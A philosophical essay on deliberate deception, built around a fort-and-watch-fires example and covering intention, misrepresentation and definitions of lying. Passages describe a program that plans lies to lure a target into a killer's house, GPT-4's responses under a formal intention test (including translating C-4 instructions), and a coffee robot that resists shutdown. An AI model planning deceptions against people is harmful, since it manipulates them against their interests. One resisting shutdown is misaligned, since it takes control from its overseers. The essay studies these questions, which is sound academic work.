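# Misintentionality and deliberate deception: acting to give another agent a false belief

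## Belief, desire and what it is for an action to miss its aim

Deliberate deception is, roughly, acting to give another agent a false belief. Philosophers have long argued over what counts as deceiving someone. Game theorists study the related questions of when misleading an opponent is advantageous and what happens once the opponent expects it. More recently, computer scientists have asked whether AI systems deceive. All of them need some account of how beliefs turn out false and actions fail, because a deceiver gives someone else a false belief to help the deceiver's own action succeed.

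Suppose Ana commands a fort that is strong with probability 0.3 and weak otherwise. She knows which it is, but Bo, who leads the army outside, knows only the probability. He gains 1 by attacking a weak fort, loses 1 by attacking a strong one and gets 0 by staying away. If p is his credence (degree of belief, from 0 to 1) that the fort is strong, his expected gain from attacking is (1 − p) − p, or 1 − 2p, so he attacks only if p is below 0.5. Based on the 0.3 probability alone, he would attack and expect to gain 0.4.

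Bo can count the fort's watch fires at night. A strong fort always shows many, and a weak one shows few unless Ana lights extra fires, which reduces her payoff by 1. Escaping attack is worth 10 to her. Suppose that the fort is weak tonight and that Bo has never considered that anyone might light fires for show. If he sees few fires, he concludes that the fort is weak and attacks, and Ana gets 0. If he sees many, his credence that the fort is strong goes to 1 and he stays away. Ana then gets 10 − 1 = 9, so she lights the extra fires.

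Something has plainly gone wrong with Bo's belief. It is much less plain whether anything has gone wrong with Ana's action.

### Fitting the world, and asking the world to fit

Discussions of this subject usually start with a story that the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe told in 1957. *Mental Capacities and Their Imperfect Exercises* (Frost, 2012) develops a theory of mistakes from it. A man goes round town with a shopping list, and a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the man's list has butter on it and he comes home with margarine, the mistake is in what he did, and changing the word on the list would not correct it. If the detective's list has butter on it when the man bought margarine, the mistake is in the list, and changing the word corrects it.

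Later philosophers, most influentially John Searle, took from this story the idea that mental states have a "direction of fit". A belief is supposed to fit the world, and should be given up when it doesn't. With a desire, the world is supposed to fit the desire, so a desire for butter is not at fault merely because there is margarine in the bag. Sobel and Copp (2001), in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, describe the contrast, which they go on to attack, as one between states that aim to track the world and states that aim to impose themselves on it. Bo's belief about the fort is supposed to match the fort. If his army advances, Ana's desire that he stay away is unsatisfied but not false.

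This seems fine as a rough guide, but it has some problems as a theory, and *A State of Besire* (2021) treats even the meaning of "direction of fit" as disputed. In Michael Smith's well-known dispositional version, a belief that something is so tends to disappear when the believer perceives that it is not so, whereas a desire tends to survive the same perception and lead the person to do something about it. Frost gives counterexamples for both desire and belief. If I want the car to be red now and see that it isn't, my desire tends to lapse, because I can see that I can't have what I want. And after years of trust, a belief in a friend's innocence can survive many contrary appearances.

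On the other common version, beliefs ought to fit the world, and the world ought to fit desires. Frost objects that the second half sounds petulant. Someone who can no longer get into last year's jeans may protest that the jeans ought to fit, but the jeans can't notice or meet the demand. Such a demand makes sense only when it falls on something that could respond to it, which in practical thought is the agent. Even then, a mere desire is not enough to set a standard. A person with an unwelcome wish to murder out of curiosity makes no mistake by failing to murder anyone. The person could botch the murder only if they had decided to commit it or otherwise intended it.

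Malle and Knobe (2001), who study how people ordinarily talk about minds, draw the same distinction between desire and intention. A woman can want to scream at her boss, for example, even after deciding not to.

So on Frost's reading, Anscombe never meant to compare beliefs with desires. She compared beliefs with performances. A belief is mistaken if it is false, and a performance is mistaken if the agent fails to do what she had in mind to do. I find this the more useful comparison for deception (if "useful" is allowed to settle anything in philosophy), because it puts

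 Bo's belief and Ana's action side by side, each with its own way of going wrong.

### How a belief goes wrong

Someone looks out of the window at night, sees a cow and takes it for a horse. John and Steve use this example, which they tentatively credit to the philosopher Jerry Fodor, in *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* to explain misrepresentation to researchers who try to work out what the parts of a neural network represent. In the terms of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, the target of a representation is the thing it is aimed at on a given occasion, here the cow, and its content is what it represents the target as, here a horse. Misrepresentation is a mismatch between the two.

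Someone at a window who sees a cow at night and thinks "horse" is mistaken only if the content of that brain state is "horse". Horses reliably set the state off, but so do cows at night. If the content were simply whatever sets the state off, it would be "horse, or cow at night", and the person would have made no mistake. Error requires a standard that the state can fail to meet. On one popular account, the standard comes from function. A heart has the function of pumping blood even when it stops, because earlier hearts pumped blood and that explains why there are hearts now. A brain state might likewise have the function of tracking horses.

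Not all readers of the dialogue were persuaded. One pointed out that perhaps nobody's ancestors ever met a cow at night, in which case selection never worked against confusing cows with horses, and it is hard to see in what sense the brain state is malfunctioning. Another preferred to look for the error in the person's predictions. On this view, someone who confidently expects a flashlight to reveal a horse, and then sees a cow, was objectively wrong. The fort example does not depend on which reader is right. Bo expects an attack to fail when it would succeed, so he is wrong by the prediction test, and any acceptable theory of content must also count him as wrong.

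I think the fires themselves misrepresent only indirectly. Steve remarks that a false statement in Wikipedia misrepresents only through the people who read it, and the same is true of watch fires. They point to a strong fort because strong forts always show them and because Bo reads them accordingly, so the error is in his belief.

### Being about something, and intending something

Philosophers call the way a thought is about something "intentionality", an unfortunate term because it has no special connection to intending. Bo's belief has intentionality because it is about the fort, and so does Ana's desire, which is about Bo. A thought can also be about something that doesn't exist, as when a child loves Santa Claus or Bo fears a garrison that isn't there.

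Intending is narrower. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) begins with three forms of intention, and Ana's case includes all of them. In the afternoon she intends to light fires after dark, which is an intention for the future. When she lights them, she does so intentionally. She also lights them with the further intention of making Bo think that the fort is strong, and deception depends above all on this further intention. Ana may foresee that the fires will also use up wood and keep the guards warm, without lighting any of them for either purpose.

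### How an action goes wrong

"Misintentionality" is a rare word with no established definition. Here it means an action's failure to match the agent's goal in acting, just as misrepresentation is a belief's failure to match the world.

The nearest established idea to misintentionality is Anscombe's mistake in performance, but misintentionality is wider and implies less blame. Anscombe also considers a man who sets out to buy shark tackle in Oxford, where no shop sells it. She would not call his failure a mistake in performance, but it is a case of misintentionality under the stipulated definition because his action fails to match its goal.

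False beliefs and failed actions also differ in timing. A false belief is mistaken for as long as someone holds it, but a shopper who still has no butter halfway round town has not yet failed to buy it.

An action often goes wrong because a belief was false. In *Dialogue on What It Means For Something to Have A Function/Purpose*, Ramana, Steve and John discuss a frog that flicks out its tongue at a bit of flying debris. The flick is for catching flies but fails, presumably because the frog's visual system treated the debris as a fly. The philosopher Lloyd Humberstone held that every mistake in performance results from a false belief. Anscombe disagreed, giving the example of a person who thinks "now I press Button A" and presses Button B. Frost defends her with a variant in which the person knows exactly where Button A is but clumsily stubs a thumb on the machine.

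Ana's case differs from those of the frog and the clumsy thumb because she has no false belief about her fort and lights the fires without a slip. The misrepresentation is Bo's, and her action works because of it.

### Success is one thing and rationality another

An action succeeds if it reaches its goal, and it is rational if it was the best choice given what the agent believed and wanted. People often confuse the two, usually after the event. The confusion is very tempting with deception because a failed trick tends to look stupid.

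Let q be Ana's credence that extra fires will keep Bo away, and suppose she is sure that he will attack if she lights none. Lighting them is worth 10q − 1 to her on average, and not lighting them is worth 0, so she should light them if q is above 0.1. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018) uses the same kind of comparison to define when an agent intended an action rather than did it by accident. The agent must have had at least one alternative, and the action's expected utility, calculated from the agent's own probabilities and utilities, must be at least as high as that of every alternative.

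Suppose q is 0.9. Lighting the fires is then worth 8 on average, so it is clearly the rational thing to do. But fog comes down, Bo sees nothing, his credence stays at 0.3 and he attacks, leaving Ana with −1. Her action was rational, but it failed. Now suppose q is 0.05, because Ana is convinced that Bo has orders to attack whatever he sees. Lighting the fires is then worth −0.5 on average. If she lights them anyway, on a whim, and Bo turns back, she succeeds by acting irrationally, at least given what she believed and wanted.

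When an agent succeeds by luck, it can be unclear whether the success was intentional. *Taking the Intentional Stance Seriously, or "Intending" to Improve Cognitive Systems* (2022) gives the example of a first-time darts player who means to hit the bullseye with every throw, hits it with the first dart and misses with the next two. The intention did lead to the throw, but experiments by Malle and Knobe in 1997 found that people also look for skill, a reliable ability to follow through, before they call an act intentional. Frost is stricter and argues that an accidental success does not really meet the standard for performances, much as a lucky guess falls short of knowledge.

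If the fog hides Ana's fires and Bo leaves because his soldiers have fallen ill, Ana gets what she wanted, though the fires had nothing to do with it. It seems cleanest to say that her goal was reached, but not by her action.

The line between success and rationality is less clear in some cases than in the fog example. Suppose you decide to get out of bed, think it best to get up, and have nothing stopping you, but you stay where you are. *On Not Getting Out of Bed* calls this execution failure and presents it as a puzzle for "Mentalists", who hold that how rational you are depends only on facts about your mind. You seem irrational, even though your beliefs, plans and judgments all seem to be in order and whether your body leaves the bed is not a fact about your mind. Ana would raise the same puzzle if she had decided to light the fires and then sat there, torch in hand. The fog doesn't raise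 it, because bad weather is not a flaw in her reasoning.

On the clear night she did light the fires, and Bo stayed away. The fires misrepresent the fort, though in a second-hand way. Whether her action missed its aim depends on what the aim was. If her aim was for the fort to be strong, the action missed, because lighting fires doesn't add soldiers to the garrison. If her aim was for Bo to believe that the fort is strong, the action succeeded, even though his belief is false.

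## When misleading another agent becomes the means to a goal

Whether Ana's fires hit or missed depended on what she was after, and her story so far fits at least four goals. She might want the fort to be strong. She might want Bo to believe that it is strong. She might want Bo to believe the truth about it, whatever the truth is. Or she might want him to stay away, and have no interest in his opinions. The goals come apart once the night can go in different ways:

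| Ana's goal | Weak fort, extra fires fool Bo, he leaves | Ana reinforces the fort, Bo sees it and leaves | Weak fort, few fires, Bo attacks | Weak fort, few fires, Bo's soldiers fall ill and he leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The fort is strong | No | Yes | No | No |
| Bo believes it is strong | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Bo believes the truth about it | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bo stays away | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

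A false belief alone satisfies only one of these goals, which is for Bo to believe that the fort is strong. This is a belief goal, meaning a goal that is met when the target believes something, whether or not the belief is true. Ana would be just as content if the belief were true, and on a night when the fort was strong, the ordinary fires would convince Bo without deceiving him. She is tempted to deceive because her fort is weak and she wants Bo to believe it is strong.

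Having a strong fort is an outcome goal, which only the state of the world can satisfy. Bo's staying away is also an outcome goal, but a false belief that the fort is strong can help bring it about. The belief isn't sufficient, because Bo might have orders to attack strong forts too, and it isn't necessary, because he might stay away if his soldiers fall ill. If Ana wants Bo to believe the fort is strong so that he will leave, his leaving is her further aim.

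If Ana's goal is for Bo to believe the truth about the fort, a false belief can never satisfy it. She would hardly have this goal if Bo were an enemy, but she might if he were an ally deciding how many soldiers to lend her.

### Wanting the fact

Fehige and Wessels (2019), in *Deception and the Desires That Speak against It*, hold that a desire for something to be true is fulfilled if and only if it is true, whatever the person believes. They oppose the view that people have only belief goals, which can seem plausible because people get no comfort from a fact they never hear about.

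One example is a death-bed promise. Mary is dying, and she makes you promise, in secret, that you will get her novel published. She wants the novel to appear, which is an outcome goal. If she only wanted to believe that it would appear, you could forget the promise afterwards, since any comfort it gives her comes when she hears it. A visitor who only wants her to die in peace has a belief goal, which an insincere promise can achieve.

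Fehige and Wessels also think that most people, most of the time and about most things, want not to have false beliefs, and want this for its own sake. This is like wanting Bo to believe the truth, except that here the believer wants it for himself. So a false belief can be bad for Bo in two ways. It causes him a loss if he stays away from a weak fort and misses a gain of 1. If he also wants not to be wrong about the fort, the false belief frustrates that desire immediately, even if he never finds out. In Fehige and Wessels' view, what counts is that the person desired the thing, so they reject the condition some philosophers would add, that a frustrated desire harms you only if you believe it is frustrated.

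They concede that desires of this kind are common but probably contingent, so Bo might not have one. They also sketch an argument that everyone must have one. Suppose a belief about frogs is a mental picture that tends to appear only when there is a frog, and a human tendency to do something is a desire to do it. Then anyone who falsely believes there is a frog also desires not to believe it falsely. They call both assumptions crude and suspect the argument fails somewhere. The assumption about tendencies seems to be where it fails, since people who tend to sneeze in bright sunlight don't usually want to.

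### What deceiving saves

Now suppose Ana can actually make the fort strong. Reinforcing it lowers her utility by 5, and Bo is sure to see the result. Extra fires still lower her utility by 1, but because of the fog they convince him only with probability 0.8. Reaching her goal, whichever goal it is, raises her utility by 10.

If she has the belief goal, reinforcement yields 10 − 5 = 5 and fires yield 0.8 × 10 − 1 = 7, so she should light the fires. If her goal is instead for the fort to be strong, reinforcement still yields 5, but the fires yield 0 − 1 = −1 because they don't strengthen it. Doing nothing yields 0. Changing only her goal therefore makes the fires her worst option instead of her best.

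More generally, let V be the value of the goal, p the probability that the trick works, f its cost and c the cost of the honest action, which is certain to work. With a belief goal, deceiving is better when

pV − f > V − c, or equivalently c − f > (1 − p)V.

In the second inequality, the left side is what the deceiver saves by not doing the real thing, and the right side is what she expects to lose because the trick may fail. Ana saves 4 and expects to lose 2. If the other numbers stay fixed, fires are the better choice whenever reinforcement costs more than 3.

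The inequality also implies that the better action can depend on how much the goal is worth. If Bo's belief were worth 30 to Ana instead of 10, the fires would yield 23 and reinforcement 25, so she should reinforce. Higher stakes favour honesty here only because the honest action is more reliable. If reinforcement might not be ready by morning, higher stakes could favour the fires.

Ana might also care about both the fort's strength and Bo's belief in it. Suppose s of the 10 depends on the fort being strong and the rest on Bo believing that it is. Reinforcement still yields 5, since it achieves both. Fires yield 0.8(10 − s) − 1, or 7 − 0.8s, which is less than 5 when s is above 2.5. So she should reinforce the fort instead of deceiving Bo if its actual strength accounts for more than a quarter of what she values. The threshold is the same if she cares only about Bo's belief but feels bad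 about leaving him with a false one. If that feeling subtracts h whenever the fires work, they yield 7 − 0.8h, and she reinforces if h is above 2.5.

With the original numbers, Ana doesn't have to deceive anyone. Reinforcement would achieve her goal and leave her 5 better off than doing nothing, though deception would leave her better off still. She must deceive only if no honest action open to her achieves the goal, perhaps because no more soldiers are available before morning. Even then, she could give up the goal instead. If reinforcement were possible but cost 12, more than the goal is worth to her, she would probably tell people afterwards that she had no choice, although she could still have reinforced.

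*Strategic Deception in Agents* (Christian, 2004) describes an earlier program, Cristiano Castelfranchi's GOLEM, that includes both kinds of deceiver. Two agents have different plans for the same toy blocks, and one can lie about its abilities to get the other's help. A "lazy" agent might lie to avoid work it could do itself, while a "pragmatic" one might lie only when it couldn't win otherwise. Ana, with reinforcement available at 5, is lazy in this sense.

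### Planning someone else's plan

So far Ana has had only one trick to consider. In most situations, a deceiver has to work out which false beliefs would help. Christian wrote a program for this, called the deception planner, while a master's student at North Carolina State University.

In the thesis's main example, Danielle's car has broken down and she is walking to a gas station to phone for help. A passerby, who is a serial killer, tells her that the phone there is out of order but that she can use the one in his house. Danielle's goal is to get her car towed. The killer's "ulterior goal", in the thesis's terms, is for her to be in his house, which is an outcome goal. He cares about her beliefs about phones only because they determine where she walks.

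The program starts with a model of its target, Danielle. The model contains her goals, the actions she can take and her preference for shorter plans. It separates what she knows, which a lie can't change, from what she only believes, which she will give up if someone tells her otherwise. It also includes rules about what she will notice on the way. For example, she can see whatever is in the room she is in.

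The program then searches for a plan that takes Danielle through the house and that she could adopt as her own. Every action in it has to help get the car towed, because she doesn't know about the killer's goal and wouldn't act to further it. The plan can, however, depend on things that are false. The phone in the house doesn't work, but the search treats it as working and adds the claim that it works to the list of things to tell her.

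Any lie on the list has to stay believable until she is inside. For each step of the plan, the program checks whether she would see something that contradicts what she has heard. She will discover that the phone is dead when she tries to use it, but by then she is already inside, as the killer wanted.

Danielle might listen to all this and still prefer the gas station. To check, the program plans on her behalf, using the beliefs she would have after the conversation. If it finds a plan that doesn't serve the killer and is at least as short as the intended one, it looks for a belief that this competing plan depends on and adds a lie to remove it. Here the lie is that the gas station's phone is out of order. The program then plans for her again, and repeats this until it finds no more competing plans or runs out of time. If it can't safely block a competing plan, it revises the intended plan.

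For Danielle, the program produces three statements, one true and two false: that there is a phone in the house, that it works, and that the one at the gas station doesn't. In a longer example, the target wants to carry a key to one room, and the deceiver wants the target to pass through another room with the key on the way. The program again produces one true statement, about where the key is, and two false ones, about which rooms connect. It includes one of the false statements only because the target knew of another route with the same number of steps.

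Ana's fires work the same way as the killer's remark about the gas station. Bo's competing plan is to attack, which depends on his believing that the fort is weak. The fires remove that belief. An agent with an outcome goal can come to target another person's beliefs in this way whenever the outcome depends on what that person does.

The program can choose a plan that involves lying even when a truthful one is available, because its scoring adds no penalty for a lie that stays hidden long enough. It doesn't distinguish between necessary and convenient lies, which makes it closer to GOLEM's lazy agent than to the pragmatic one.

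It also depends on a target who is easy to deceive. Danielle has no model of the passerby, so she never questions why he is being so helpful. Christian assumes that another process has already determined which lies she would believe, and he did not test the program on real agents. He does point out that a better-informed target has more competing plans for the deceiver to block, and that no set of lies will work against a target who knows enough.

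Danielle's goals are fixed too. Christian suggests that a later version could let the deceiver trigger new goals in the target. That is plausible, given that Fehige and Wessels think that people can be badly wrong about their own desires and that large sectors of the economy work to mislead them about those desires.

### Which effects were the point

The deception planner receives the killer's goal as an input. Usually nobody has written down an agent's goals, and an action has many effects, so it takes some work to tell which effects the agent intended.

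In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) propose that an agent intended an effect of its action if guaranteeing the same effect under another action would make that other action just as good for the agent. For example, if a man burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys a neighbour's car in the process, he intended to get the money, because he would have left the garage alone if he were going to get the money anyway. He didn't intend to destroy the car, because he would have started the fire even if the car were going to be destroyed anyway.

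Ana's fires yield 7 on average, and lighting none yields 0 because Bo attacks. If Bo were guaranteed to believe the fort is strong even when she lights none, she would get the full 10 without burning any wood. That is at least as good as 7, so she intended him to have the belief. Guaranteeing that he stays away would also give her 10, so she intended that as well. But guaranteeing only that the wood burns would leave Bo free to attack, and she would get at most 0, so using up the wood was a side effect.

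The false belief is therefore an instrumental goal, which an agent pursues as a means to something else. Ward and colleagues give the example of a robot that fetches coffee, which has to get the beans, work the machine and resist anyone who tries to switch it off before it finishes. By the test, it intends all of these steps, because it would skip any that was going to happen anyway.

The test also shows that Bo's belief doesn't explain why Ana lights fires rather than reinforcing the fort, since Bo would end up with the same belief either way. The belief is her reason for lighting fires rather than doing nothing, and she chooses fires over reinforcement because they take fewer resources.

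In its formal version the test uses a causal model of the agent's situation as the agent sees it. The model has variables for the agent's decision, for what happens as a result and for the agent's utility. A "setting" is one complete way for everything left to chance to turn out. The agent intentionally causes an outcome, in a setting where it occurs, if the outcome belongs to a set Y for which

E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π′, with Y held as it would be under π in the settings W].

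U is the agent's utility, E its expected value, π the policy the agent followed, and π′ another policy it could have followed. W must include the setting in question. Y and W must also be minimal, meaning that removing anything from either would make the inequality false. This keeps side effects out of Y and lucky accidents out of W.

Suppose Ana faces two settings, a clear night with probability 0.8 and a foggy one with probability 0.2. The left side is 7. On the right side, she lights no fires, but on a clear night Bo still believes what the fires would have made him believe. This gives 0.8 × 10 = 8, and since 7 is no more than 8, she still intended the belief. The right side is 8 rather than 10 because the fires would have failed in the fog, and the formal test guarantees Bo's belief only in settings where her action would have caused it.

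If Bo's soldiers fall ill and he would have left whatever Ana did, she didn't intentionally cause him to leave that night, even though she lit the fires to make him leave. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent intentionally causes only outcomes that, according to its own model, its decision actually causes.

### Fires for warmth

Another commander, in another weak fort, has never heard of Bo. He lights extra fires because his guards are cold. Their warmth is worth 3 to him and the fires cost 1, so lighting them is worth 2. If Bo were guaranteed to believe the fort is strong, lighting no fires would still be worth 0 to the commander, because his model of the world doesn't include Bo. He would still do better by lighting them, so he didn't intend the belief. If the guards were guaranteed to be warm, lighting no fires would be worth 3, which is more than 2, so he did intend to warm them. If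 Bo happens to be outside counting fires, he ends up with the same false belief that Ana would have given him. As interpreted in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026), the intention requirement excludes this kind of accidental misleading from the definition of deception.

Suppose Ana has both motives, and the guards' warmth is worth 4 to her. Lighting the fires then yields 8 + 4 − 1 = 11. In the formal version, on a clear night, lighting no fires is worth 8 if only the belief is guaranteed, 4 if only the warmth is guaranteed, and 12 if both are. With only the belief guaranteed, she would still light the fires to warm the guards. Only guaranteeing both makes lighting no fires worth more than 11, so both belong in the set and she intended both.

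If the warmth is worth only 0.5, the fires yield 7.5. Guaranteeing the belief still gives 8, which is now enough on its own, so the warmth drops out of the minimal set and counts as a side effect, even if Ana was thinking fondly of her guards when she lit the first fire. The dividing line is 1, the cost of the fires, above which she would light them for the guards alone.

This seems a little harsh on minor motives. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, which contains the definition that the 2024 test builds on, reports a similar problem. A student studies to get good grades and a job, but in the simplest model the definition implies that the student doesn't intend to get the job. If the model also includes a variable for the sense of accomplishment that good grades bring, the student intends both. The paper accepts that intention depends on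 the choice of variables. This is uncomfortable because it means that what Ana intended depends partly on how her situation is modeled.

### Where the test gives trouble

The earlier definition also required an intended outcome to be the best one possible, a requirement the 2024 test drops. *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021) argues that this is too strict, because an intended outcome can be merely good enough. Ward and colleagues add that the best outcome may be one the agent can't influence. Their example is an algorithm that is rewarded when people watch videos, and rewarded most when someone falls asleep with the app running. Under the earlier definition, the algorithm intends people to watch only when they are asleep.

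The 2024 test uses a narrow idea of intention. A third commander might light fires for warmth, knowing that Bo is watching and will get the wrong idea, but not caring. The test treats him just like the commander who had never heard of Bo, because guaranteeing Bo's belief wouldn't stop him from lighting the fires. When an agent foresees an effect as almost certain without wanting it, lawyers call this indirect or oblique intent, and the 2021 paper tries to extend the formal definitions to include it. It would be odd to group someone who knowingly misleads Bo with someone who has no idea that he exists, but the 2024 test can't separate them on its own.

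An observer may also not know what the agent believes or values. Ward and colleagues therefore offer a behavioural version, in which the observer guarantees an effect in advance and sees whether the agent then acts differently. They prove that the two versions agree for an agent that always chooses what is best and departs from the alternative only when doing so is strictly better. They then test GPT-4, an OpenAI language model from 2023. When a user reports a heart attack, GPT-4 tells them to call for emergency help. When the user adds that an ambulance is already coming, it gives advice about aspirin instead, so by the behavioural test it intended the user to get help. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) later built tests of language models on the same definition.

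In a less reassuring case, GPT-4 translates French instructions for making the explosive C-4 into English on request, but refuses when the user adds that they already know how to make C-4. Taken at face value, the behavioural test implies that GPT-4 intended the user to learn how to make it. Ward and colleagues suggest that mentioning C-4 may have changed what the model took the text to be about, or shifted it from trying to be helpful to trying to be harmless. The same problem arises with the commander who has never heard of Bo. If a messenger tells him that an army outside already thinks his fort is strong, he may well put out the fires and run to the walls. Because he changed his behaviour, the test implies that he intended to mislead the army, even though he hadn't known about it until the messenger told him.

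There is also no agreement that a test of this kind is the right approach. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) describes formally defining intention as an open problem and reports that a well-known textbook on multiagent systems calls the attempt "the road to hell". One alternative treats an intention as a goal that the agent persists in, and another as part of a plan. Either would fit Ana's intention in the afternoon. The 2024 test is about the intention with which an agent acts, which Ward and colleagues explicitly distinguish from intentions for the future.

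The most important objection for deception concerns effects that the agent can't separate. According to the legal scholar Kimberly Ferzan, the usual view is that you intend a result if it is why you acted, which is close to the 2024 test. But on that view someone could intend to cut off a person's head without intending to kill them, which hardly anyone accepts. Ana could make the same excuse. She wanted Bo to believe that the fort was strong, and the belief was false only because the fort was weak. Bo acts on what he believes whether or not it is true, so the belief's falsity doesn't help keep him away, and by the test Ana didn't intend the belief to be false.

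Ferzan replies that an intention includes the meanings the actor gives to its object. Ana knew her fort was weak, so on this view she intended Bo to believe something false, even though the belief's falsity was not one of her reasons for lighting the fires.

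## What makes misleading someone deception

Ana's excuse was that she wanted Bo to believe the fort was strong and didn't need that belief to be false. This excuse doesn't help her under the usual definition of deception. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), the philosopher James Mahon describes the traditional view that deceiving someone means intentionally causing them to have a false belief that you know or believe to be false. In the philosopher Thomas Carson's wording, the deceiver only has to intend to cause the belief. The belief must also be false, and the deceiver must know this, but she doesn't have to intend its falsity. Both conditions hold in Ana's case whatever she wanted, so we don't need to settle whether Ferzan is right about what she intended.

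### Four conditions and some awkward cases

Ana deceives Bo only if she intentionally causes him to hold a false belief that she does not hold herself.

"Deceive" is a success verb, like "win". If fog hides the fires, Ana has only tried to deceive Bo. She also fails if the belief she gives him turns out to be true. If two hundred soldiers slip in through the back gate at dusk without her knowing, and she then lights her fires, Bo correctly concludes that the fort is strong. She meant to mislead him, but she hasn't deceived him about the fort's strength. He is probably still wrong about why so many fires are burning.

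The condition that Ana cause the belief is harder to state. Suppose an out-of-date report has already convinced Bo that the fort is strong when he arrives. Seeing only a few fires would have changed his mind, but Ana lights many and he goes on believing it. She gave him no new belief, so under the traditional wording this isn't deception. That is hard to accept, since she did the same thing as before for the same reason. Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan argued in 1977 that it is enough if the target would have given up the false belief had the deceiver not acted. One of Carson's definitions covers such cases by adding "or persist in believing".

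Suppose Ana piles hay against a small gate in the back wall, and Bo's scout walks past without noticing it. Heidenreich (2016), in *The formal-logical characterisation of lies, deception, and associated notions*, reports that Chisholm and Feehan also count it as deception to prevent someone from acquiring a belief. On Heidenreich's reading, such a deception succeeds if the target continues to believe that the proposition isn't true. But if Bo believes there is no gate, the hay keeps a false belief in place, and Carson's addition already covers that. The case is harder if Bo has never wondered about gates and so has no belief about them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists as disputed whether deception must aim at false beliefs or can aim at preventing true ones. Counting all prevention as deception would be too broad, because locking a drawer would then deceive everyone who might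 have read the letters in it.

Some philosophers add that the deceiver must cause the false belief by producing evidence for it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Andrew wants Ben to believe that there are vampires in England. Andrew deceives Ben if he writes a book that purports to prove this and the book convinces Ben, but not if he operates on Ben's brain to produce the belief. The condition implies that Andrew doesn't deceive Ben by getting him to read someone else's book on the subject. This seems wrong, at least if Andrew knows the book is nonsense. Someone who passes on a letter, knowing it is forged, seems to deceive the reader as surely as the forger does.

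Under this definition, a person can deceive someone with a true statement, or without saying anything. John asks Mary, whom he is dating, whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week. She replies that Valentino has been ill with mononucleosis for two weeks. This is true, but she went out with Valentino last night. If John concludes that she hasn't seen Valentino, she has deceived John by telling him something true, which philosophers call paltering.

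An honest mistake fails a different condition, that the deceiver must not share the false belief. Steffi wrongly thinks there is no philosophy talk on Friday and tells Paul so. She means him to believe it, and he does, but she isn't deceiving him because she believes it too. Without this condition, a teacher who unknowingly taught errors from an outdated textbook would be deceiving the class.

It is less clear how strong this condition should be. Michael has no opinion about whether a bridge is safe. He convinces Gertrude that it is, and it happens to be dangerous. He didn't believe what he told her, but he didn't disbelieve it either. Another of Carson's definitions counts him as a deceiver because it requires only that the deceiver not believe the claim. The definitions compare as follows:

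| Case | Traditional definition | Carson, if not believing the claim is enough | Carson, if keeping a false belief in place is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's fires give Bo a false belief | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ana's fires keep Bo's false belief in place | No | No | Yes |
| Michael vouches for the bridge | No | Yes | No |
| Mary's true answer misleads John | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hay hides a gate that Bo never thinks about | No | No | No |
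| Steffi passes on her own mistake | No | No | No |

Someone could adopt both of Carson's changes, and the combined definition seems to fit these cases best. It still excludes the hay case, which is concealment.

### Lying and bullshit

Ana deceives Bo without lying to him, because lighting fires isn't making a statement, though it could be if the two armies had agreed on a code. On the traditional definition, a lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false, made to another person with the intention that this person believe it. A lie doesn't have to succeed or even be false. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, the prisoner Pablo Ibbieta thinks that his comrade Gris is hiding with some cousins, so he tells his interrogators to look in the cemetery. Gris happens to be there. Ibbieta has lied to his interrogators but hasn't deceived them about where Gris is.

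Many philosophers now doubt that lying requires an intention to deceive. A witness who is afraid of the defendant may testify falsely while hoping that nobody believes it. It seems natural to say that the witness lied, though some philosophers disagree.

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used "bullshit" for statements by people who don't care whether what they say is true. The difference is easy to see in logical notation. Let C mean that speaker i communicates p to listener j, B that someone believes something, and I that someone intends it. Heidenreich finds that a 2010 definition of lying by Chiaki Sakama and colleagues meets all the conditions that most philosophers accept:

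C_ij p ∧ B_i ¬p ∧ I_i B_j p.

A liar says p, believes that p is false, and intends the listener to believe p. A bullshitter says p while believing neither p nor its opposite (¬B_i p ∧ ¬B_i ¬p), and may or may not intend the listener to believe p. A consultant paid by the page may fill a report with bullshit without caring whether anyone believes it, whereas Michael wants Gertrude to believe him about the bridge. So whether successful bullshit can be deception depends on which of Carson's wordings one accepts.

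Isaac and Bridewell (2014), in *Mindreading Deception in Dialog*, sort misleading statements by the speaker's motive. Pratt tells Jones that Smith was promoted for flattering the boss, but Jones thinks Smith earned the promotion. If Pratt believes what he said, he is mistaken. If he knows it is false, he is lying, and if he neither knows nor cares whether it is true, he is bullshitting. If he means only that Smith flatters the boss, which is true, but hopes Jones will wrongly conclude that this is why Smith was promoted, he is paltering. The liar, the bullshitter and the palterer each have what Isaac and Bridewell call an ulterior motive, a goal that outranks the ordinary conversational goal of saying only what one believes.

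This avoids the argument about whether liars intend to be believed. It is also useful in practice, because Jones should offer Pratt evidence if he is mistaken, whereas if Pratt is lying, Jones should find out what he is after. But it is too broad as a definition of deception. Pratt might be bullshitting only because he enjoys arguing at the water cooler, in which case he has an ulterior motive but isn't trying to give anyone a false belief.

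### Does a deceiver have to mean it?

Steffi tells Paul, correctly, that the lecture programme includes a talk on "Lewis and the Christians". She means the philosopher David Lewis, but Paul comes away expecting a talk about C. S. Lewis. Most of the philosophers in this debate would say that she misled Paul but did not deceive him, because she did it by accident and they reserve "deceive" for intentional cases.

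Alfred Mele disagrees that deception must be intentional. In 1997 he pointed out that a person can say "unless I am deceived, I left my keys in the car", where "deceived" means "mistaken". The *Oxford English Dictionary* also gives an active sense, to cause someone to believe what is false. In that sense, Mele accidentally deceived his son when he told him, wrongly, that his son's keys were on Mele's desk.

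Mele is right that English speakers use "deceive" in this broad sense, which requires no intention, and a false belief about the keys causes the son the same trouble whatever his father intended. The broad sense is also useful for thinking about self-deception. If deceiving always required an intention, people who deceive themselves would have to try to make themselves believe something they already think is false, and it is hard to see how anyone could succeed.

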